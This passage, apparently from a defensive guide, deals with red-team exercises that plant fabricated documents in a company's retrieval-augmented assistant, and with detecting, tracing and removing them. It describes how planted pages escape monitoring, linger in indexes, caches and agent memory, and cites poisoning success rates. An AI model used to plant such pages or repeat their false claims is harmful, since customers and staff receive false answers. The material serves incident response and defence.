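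Microsoft lists spikes in user reports among the signals worth monitoring. An obscure subject may never produce a spike, and D-09 produced only one complaint in 30 days. The software should therefore group complaints by the answer's source page and keep the count for months. Three complaints about the same page in ten weeks justify checking it, even though they would not stand out in weekly totals.

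Sending complaints to page owners will take some of their time. If an assistant answers 2,000 questions a day and 1% lead to a complaint, the help desk receives 20 a day. If these are spread evenly among 40 owners, each gets one every two days, or fewer if the help desk first checks the retrieved chunks and filters out complaints caused by the model's own mistakes. Microsoft argues that needless escalation does little harm and late escalation can do a great deal. That holds at 20 complaints a day, but at 2,000 the owners would soon stop reading them.

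The shop should still not treat complaints as its main detector, because they arrive only after someone has received a false answer.

### Choosing what to fix first

Monitoring can fail at several points for a single missed document, and fixing any one of them might be enough to catch it. The newsletter's editor could have seen D-09 within a day if the alert had gone to the right person, and within eight days if the complaint had. Both fixes look worthwhile for this document, but the shop should check how many other missed documents each would have caught.

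Suppose the blue team missed 14 of the 24 planted documents, including D-09.

| Repair | Missed documents it would have put in front of an owner |
|---|---|
| Notify owners of every edit | 12 |
| Send alerts to owners | 6 |
| Send complaints to owners | 3 |

Sending alerts and complaints to document owners would have covered 7 of the 14 documents, counting once the two that had both. Sending notices of every edit would have covered 12, all except two crawled pages with no owner. These are upper limits on how many errors owners would catch, because an owner may ignore a notice or miss the error. Edit notices will also be the most numerous, which makes them the easiest to ignore. The shop might reasonably start with alerts and complaints, then try edit notices on its most important pages.

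Microsoft's *Observability for Generative AI and agentic AI systems* suggests tracking the share of known abuse scenarios that a company's logs and other monitoring data cover. The shop can calculate something similar by asking a colleague who has not seen the register to start from each planted document's first false answer and trace it back to the account that wrote the document. If 15 documents produced a false answer and the colleague can trace 6 of them, coverage is 40%. Better logging can raise this figure before detection times improve, so it is a useful early check on the repairs.

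### What production tests have shown

No operator seems to have published how long its staff took to find false documents planted in a production retrieval-augmented system during an exercise. Some may have run such exercises privately. Companies have good reason to keep the results secret, since attackers could learn from a report on missed documents where to plant their own.

Published tests don't measure how long fabricated documents go unnoticed in retrieval-augmented systems. Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well* measured attack success by giving AI search agents fabricated web content in controlled tests. About 80% of queries returned exactly the answer the attacker wanted, and nearly one in four still went wrong when more than 100,000 clean documents were present. A bachelor's thesis, *Automated Red-Teaming Framework for RAG Systems*, tested whether manipulated requests could extract planted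 secrets from an invented company's system, without using production data. The Wikipedia tests did measure detection, but by volunteers who could see and edit the page.

The evidence for the four gaps is therefore mostly indirect.

| Gap | What sources document | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| No record of who changed the page, or of its version | Copilot's documented fields for accessed files and the Coalition's attributes include no document version | That this delays the detection of planted documents |
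| Answers logged without chunks | Microsoft reports that many organisations lack AI-specific signals, without giving a number | How many omit the chunks in particular |
| Alerts without an owner | The Coalition's example table has no content owner | That alerts get lost between teams in practice |
| Complaints filed as model errors | Microsoft warns that defenders may learn of incidents from complaints and that poor categories lose information | How often a false page lies behind such a complaint |

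The first gap is the best supported because anyone can check for it in a product's documentation. The other three follow from how companies commonly divide the work, so an operator should test whether they apply. For example, an operator that already sends every complaint to the page's owner doesn't have the fourth gap.

### The privacy cost of better logs

Employees ask assistants about illness, pay and disputes with their managers. A log of every question, answer and retrieved passage collects all of this in one place. Promptfoo, which sells testing tools for AI systems, counts default logging of prompts and responses as a vulnerability because it creates lasting copies of sensitive data. Office 365 IT Pros' *Can Microsoft 365 Copilot Access Archive Mailboxes?* notes that Copilot's diagnostic logs reveal sensitive information to administrators.

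Security guidance often recommends more logging. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, calls for "comprehensive capture" of system events and user interactions. Microsoft's incident-response post acknowledges that minimal logging and short retention protect users but leave investigators with less evidence of what a user saw. It advises companies to resolve this tradeoff before an incident, when nobody is under pressure.

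One compromise is to log each retrieved passage's identifier and hash instead of its text. A page on redundancy terms that the assistant retrieves 500 times is then not copied into the log 500 times, and an investigator with permission can look up the passage in the document store. This works only if the store keeps old versions, because someone may have corrected the text since it was retrieved. The log can still reveal private information, such as the fact that a named employee's question retrieved the redundancy page. The organization can replace names with codes and let only two or three people match the codes to employees.

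According to TechInformed, Microsoft Copilot's audit logs identify the user, the time and the files but don't hold the full prompt and response, which investigators must find through separate compliance tools. For D-09, investigators could have traced the complaint to the page using the audit entries alone.

Retrieval records would not have been enough to count the false answers, since only some retrievals lead to one. In an exercise, the control team knows the false claim in advance, so software can check each answer as the assistant gives it and record only whether it contains the claim. In a real attack, nobody knows which claim to look for until someone finds the page, so the shop can count only the false answers it has kept.

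The other compromise is to delete logs on a schedule, but the shop has to keep them for longer than detection takes. With a seven-day limit, the answer of 11 March would have been deleted by 18 March, before the exercise was half over. With a 30-day limit, it would have been kept until 10 April, perhaps not long enough for the debrief. The shop could keep the text of answers for 60 days and the identifiers for 180 days, the same period Microsoft retains audit records for other companies' AI applications. If a false page went undetected for a year, both records of the early answers would be gone, and the shop would never know how many people those answers had misled.

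Microsoft recommends writing such choices into a data contract, an agreement on what data the system collects, who can read it and when it is deleted. Employees should be able to read the contract, because they may stop asking the assistant sensitive questions if they discover the logging by accident.

### From a finding to a working rule

*Lockbox* (Thotempudi, Batta and colleagues, 2026) describes how defenders read red-team reports, work out which attacks they could have detected, and write and deploy new detection rules. This can take several weeks, depending on the report's complexity, and the company stays exposed to the same attack in the meantime.

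Thotempudi and colleagues, who all work for Microsoft, give no data to support that estimate, and the reports they have in mind describe break-ins to computer networks, not false documents. Their paper is mainly about protecting those reports while an AI system analyses them. The analysis is meant to shorten the delay, but they don't measure how much time it saves.

A delay of several weeks before the new rule starts would matter to the shop. Suppose an attacker had planted a similar page on 5 March, the same day as D-09. The exercise ended on 4 April. If the debrief took one week and the new rule another three, the rule would start on 2 May, when the attacker's page had been in the index for 58 days. The rule would find the page only if the shop also ran it on old documents.

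None of the missed chances to catch D-09 was due to a missing detection rule, so although AI may speed up rule writing, that would not close these gaps. *How AI Agents Are Turning Threat Intelligence Into Validated Detections* (adityakumar60, 2026) describes CTI-REALM, a Microsoft Research benchmark that tests whether AI agents can turn reports about attackers into working detection rules. The shop can reroute alerts and complaints in an afternoon, but adding chunk identifiers to the answer log may mean waiting for a supplier.

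The shop can also rely on staff until the software is ready. Microsoft's incident-response post describes limiting the harm within the first hour, widening the search over the next 24 hours and allowing longer for a permanent repair. After the debrief, for example, one employee could read the daily list of changed pages until owners start receiving automatic notices.

The control team should record the date of each finding, who is responsible for the repair and when it took effect. It can then test the repair by planting a few new documents that the same gap would have let through. The repair works if an alert about a false page now reaches the page's owner within a day. An alert that goes to another unread mailbox shows the shop that the gap remains, before an attacker can benefit from it.

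## Removing a document and finding the answers it affected

The assistant can keep repeating the false claim even after an alert reaches the right person. D-07 stayed in the index for four days after an employee recognised the error. Deleting a page doesn't always end the problem, because the software may already have copied its text elsewhere and people may have received answers based on it.

Suppose that an intruder, not a red team, publishes the false 180-day returns policy on the shop's wiki.

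### Where the copies are

| Copy of the false policy | Why it can remain after the page has gone | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Chunks and embeddings | The index keeps them until a job updates it | Delete them by document identifier, then rebuild |
| Cached answers | The software reuses a stored answer without searching again | Clear the cache |
| Summaries | A model has blended the 180 days into a summary of several policies | Write the summary again from the other pages |
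| Agent memory | An AI agent has saved the limit for later conversations | Replace it with the correct limit |
| New documents | An employee has pasted the answer into a help page or a ticket | Search for the claim and correct each page |
| Backups | Restoring one brings the page back | Exclude the page from any restore |
| Answers already sent | Customers have read them | Contact the customers |

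Chunks and embeddings seem to be the easiest to delete. Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues (*Ghost Echoes*, 2026) deleted synthetic records from five vector stores, the databases that hold embeddings, and repeated the searches that had found them. In 270 trials, no store returned a deleted record among its first 40 results. The researchers waited at least two seconds before searching two of the stores and five seconds before a third.

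They also argue that a deleted record continues to influence searches, but their evidence is weak. After they deleted the top result, the average position of the five best matches shifted by 0.15, compared with 0.04 after they deleted a similar record from outside the top five. But removing the top result would change that average in any case, and the shift was the same after they rebuilt the index without the record.

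Text a model has written from several documents is harder to clean. Deleting a summary of ten policies because one was false also removes the summary of the other nine. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), which concerns conversations with language models, proposes recording which messages were used to write each summary, so that the software can rewrite it from the remaining messages. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), few agent memory systems do anything similar. Many only rank old memories lower, so the right question can still retrieve them. Others delete the memory the user sees but leave the summaries and embeddings made from it.

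Deleting a false memory also doesn't give the agent the correct fact. In tests in *MemShift* (2026), software deleted memories that came from outdated records, and the memory system Mem0 then answered only 25% to 31% of the affected items correctly. The shop should store the 30-day limit when it deletes the 180-day one.

Some retrieval systems, known as GraphRAG, build a network of names and facts from the documents and search that. *Lightfoot* (Allu, 2026) reviewed 17 open-source systems of this kind and found that only five could delete a document. Allu, who works for the software company Yellow.ai, then deleted a tenth of a collection of 11,402 passages from each of three systems. Allu's own system took 14 seconds. LightRAG took 3.7 hours and 2,187 calls to a language model, because it had to rewrite every description that drew on a deleted passage. Deleting a single page would take much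 less time, but an operator should time such a deletion before an incident happens.

### Deleted pages that still shaped answers

*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration that deleted documents could still influence a commercial assistant. The researchers filled a SharePoint drive, a shared store for company files, with documents generated from HotpotQA and tested Microsoft 365 Copilot on it. After deleting a document, or the relevant text within it, they repeated the same question until the answer changed.

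| What they deleted | How long Copilot's answers still used it |
|---|---|
| A false document | 42 seconds |
| False text within a document | 74 seconds |
| A genuine document | 164 seconds |
| Genuine text within a document | 183 seconds |

RoyChowdhury and colleagues attribute the delay to Copilot indexing and caching documents periodically rather than whenever they change. These times are for the 2024 product, and Microsoft may have changed its indexing since, so an operator should measure the delay after a deletion on its own system.

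A three-minute delay adds little exposure, since at 20 questions a day the shop would expect only 0.04 more false answers. The loss of evidence is more serious. Copilot's answer still linked to the false document, but the link led to an error page, so the reader couldn't check who had written it. An intruder who deletes a page after a week also breaks the links in all the earlier answers that cited it. The shop can preserve this evidence by setting its wiki and drive to keep deleted files and their edit histories.

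The researchers also describe how a falsehood can remain in the system after its source is deleted. An employee saves a false answer from the assistant in a new document, and the intruder then deletes the original fabricated document. The assistant can now retrieve the falsehood from the employee's document, which has a trustworthy author and a working link. In the shop, this could easily happen through support tickets, since the assistant indexes them along with the replies.

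Copilot's answers changed within minutes. A system that doesn't update its index automatically can keep using a withdrawn page until someone intervenes, as happened in Eric's small August 2026 test of the 180-day policy. Eric used synthetic data and ran the system five times in each of four states.

| State of the collection | Runs in which the model received the 180-day version |
|---|---|
| Only the genuine version published | 0 of 5 |
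| False version published and indexed | 5 of 5 |
| False version withdrawn, collection not rebuilt | 5 of 5 |
| False version withdrawn, collection rebuilt | 0 of 5 |

In the third state, the list of sources correctly showed the false version as withdrawn, so an administrator who checked only that list would have thought the problem was over.

The test shows how the failure happens but doesn't measure how often it happens. Eric designed the system so that withdrawing a version didn't start a rebuild. The retriever also always returned the same chunk for the same question, so five runs prove little more than one would. In a real company, a failed rebuild job, a blocked queue or a cache that keeps entries too long could have the same effect.

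### From a wrong answer to the page behind it

Someone has to find a false page before removing it. If the answer log lists the retrieved chunks, finding the page may take only a few minutes. If it doesn't, a traceback tool can search for the page using the question and the wrong answer.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe how RAGForensics does this:

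1. It retrieves the five texts that best match the question.
2. It asks a language model whether each text would lead to the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true.
3. It sets aside the texts that would, and searches again.
4. It stops when it has five texts that don't support the reported answer.

With one false page among the first five texts, the tool needs two rounds and ten judgements.

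The researchers tested RAGForensics against three attacks on three public collections, using 50 wrong answers per combination. It classified 97.4% to 99.6% of texts correctly, wrongly flagging at most 2.7% of genuine texts and missing at most 3.2% of planted ones. When the researchers adapted the planted texts to mislead the judging model, accuracy was still at least 96.4%.

Real complaints would be a harder test than the main experiments, where every wrong answer came from a successful attack, usually with five planted texts. A help desk also receives complaints about the model's own mistakes. To check for these with RAGForensics, the operator removes the flagged texts and asks the question again. If the same wrong answer comes back, Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attack did not cause it. The shop could use this check on tickets that the help desk would otherwise close as "AI error".

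RAGForensics relies on the complaint being right. If a customer reports the correct 30-day answer as wrong, the tool will look for pages that support 30 days and probably flag the genuine policy. The policy's owner should therefore confirm that the answer is false before anyone runs the tool, and should approve each removal.

RAGForensics also can't trace attacks that aim to cause random errors instead of a chosen answer. It searches the collection it is given, so if the index has changed since the answer was generated, the operator should run it on a snapshot from that date.

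A later method, RAGOrigin, also starts from a question and a wrong answer. According to *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025), it narrows the collection to a few candidate texts, scores how responsible each was for the answer, and adjusts the cut-off between planted and genuine texts to suit the attack.

### Containing the false policy

Once the shop has identified the page, it can work through these steps in order:

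1. Preserve evidence by copying the page, its edit history, the index and the answer logs.
2. Quarantine the source, by suspending the page from retrieval and stopping the synchronisation job from copying it again.
3. Remove the derived copies, including cached answers, summaries and agent memories.
4. Rebuild the index from approved pages.
5. Repeat the questions that produced the false answer.
6. Search the logs for other answers that contained the claim.
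7. Notify the people who received them.

The shop should copy the evidence first because the later steps can destroy it. When Allu's system deletes a document, for example, it also deletes the lines of its query log that cite the document. That helps when someone has asked the company to erase personal data, but here it would erase the shop's record of which questions had retrieved the false policy. If copying takes more than a few minutes, or the claim is dangerous, the shop should suspend the page before copying, which hides the page without destroying anything.

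Quarantine has to include the source as well as the chunks, because otherwise the next synchronisation job may put the deleted chunks back. The shop can build the new index alongside the old one and switch over in one step, so that customers never search a half-finished index.

Removing a fabricated page is better than adding a warning label, but a label can help with genuine pages that have expired. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) reports that outdated documents led models to give wrong answers to questions they otherwise got right. Adding dates made little difference, but large models responded almost perfectly when the text explicitly stated when it stopped applying. If the shop has to keep last year's returns policy for older purchases, the policy should state which purchases it covers, ideally in every chunk.

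The Coalition for Secure AI's Poison-RAG plan covers the middle of this sequence with its quarantine, review and rebuild steps. The review is a useful addition to the shop's list because a detector or an employee may have flagged a genuine page, which the owner can still restore from quarantine.

The framework's Poison-RAG plan has no steps for copying evidence, clearing caches, repeating the questions or finding the people who received false answers. Other parts of the framework cover most of these, but an operator who uses only the Poison-RAG plan would miss them. The general workflow recommends making forensic copies before containment, trying to reproduce the attack after the repair and communicating with users. The plan for poisoned agent memory includes purging the records and, if necessary, resetting the agent.

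### Finding the people who were misled

Suppose the false policy was in the index for 14 days and the assistant retrieved it 20 times a day. The shop has 280 answers to check, and if 40% of them repeated the false claim, 112 were wrong.

Searching the logs for the page's chunk identifiers finds these 280 answers, if the logs record them. This search misses answers that came from the cache, because the software didn't retrieve anything for them. It also misses answers based on an employee's copy of the claim, because the copy has a different identifier. Searching for the claim itself can find both kinds, but may miss an answer with "about six months" instead of "180 days". The shop should run both searches and have someone read the results.

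The message to customers should give the false limit and the correct one, and explain what to do if they have already missed the real deadline. The shop also has to decide whether to accept late returns from people who relied on its assistant. If it doesn't know who asked the questions, it can put a notice on the returns page and have the assistant mention the correction whenever someone asks about returns.

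### Measuring containment and removal

Time to containment runs from the indexing of the fabricated document until its false claim stops reaching answers by any route. Time to verified removal runs from the same point until the operator has checked that the system has no usable copy left. An invented timeline for the refund policy shows how much the two times can differ.

| Time | Event | Days since indexing |
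|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 June, 09:00 | The software indexes the false policy | 0 |
| Monday 15 June, 09:00 | The policy's owner recognises it as false | 14 |
| Monday 15 June, 15:00 | An administrator suspends the page | 14.25 |
| Tuesday 16 June, 15:00 | The last cached answer expires | 15.25 |
| Thursday 18 June, 09:00 | The rebuilt system passes every check | 17 |

The time to containment is 15.25 days. If the shop stopped measuring when the administrator suspended the page, it would miss a full day of cached answers. It can confirm the time only afterwards, by finding the last false answer in the logs.

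To verify removal, the shop should check that:

- the page is still absent after the next scheduled synchronisation
- no index or replica contains its chunk identifiers or the hash of its text
- a search for the claim finds nothing in caches, summaries, agent memories or other documents
- the target questions, worded in several ways, no longer retrieve it.

Test questions alone cannot confirm that a removed document has stopped affecting answers. If 20 independent questions produce no false answers, up to 14% of similar questions could still produce one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends measuring deletion separately from task success, because a system can complete its task while a deleted fact still influences the answer.

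Allu ran a stricter test by building a fresh index from the remaining documents and comparing it with the index after deletion. For his system, the two matched exactly. For another system, HippoRAG 2, they matched on the main collection apart from tiny rounding differences. On a small collection full of similar customer names, HippoRAG 2's index had 7,558 links between names after the deletion, compared with 8,123 in a fresh index. The missing links could make searches slightly worse, but they don't mean that deleted text remained. Most operators can skip the comparison and use the fresh index, as long as they build it only from approved pages and also clear the caches.

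Even after the shop has verified the removal, the 180-day policy may come back if an administrator restores an old backup in August. The shop should therefore keep the list of checks and repeat them after every restore.

### Removing the exercise's own documents

The control team should apply the same checks to its planted documents. Its register already contains the identifiers, hashes and claims to search for.

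This also gives the shop a removal time for every planted document, including those the blue team never found, so an exercise with 10 detections among 24 documents can still produce 24 removal times. For documents that the control team withdraws, the clock should start when the team requests removal. If it started at indexing, the result would mostly reflect the withdrawal date the team chose.

These times will probably be shorter than in a real attack, because the control team knows where it put everything. For a more realistic test, the team can give an administrator only the title of one false page, ask for every copy, and compare the copies found with the register and with the results of a search for the claim.

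Like the register, the snapshot for the debrief has to be stored where the assistant can't retrieve it, and it needs a deletion date. The final report has to be kept from the assistant too, which is easier to forget. If someone saves the report on the shared drive, the synchronisation job may index it, and the assistant may again repeat the fabricated claim that the newsletter comes out on Tuesdays.
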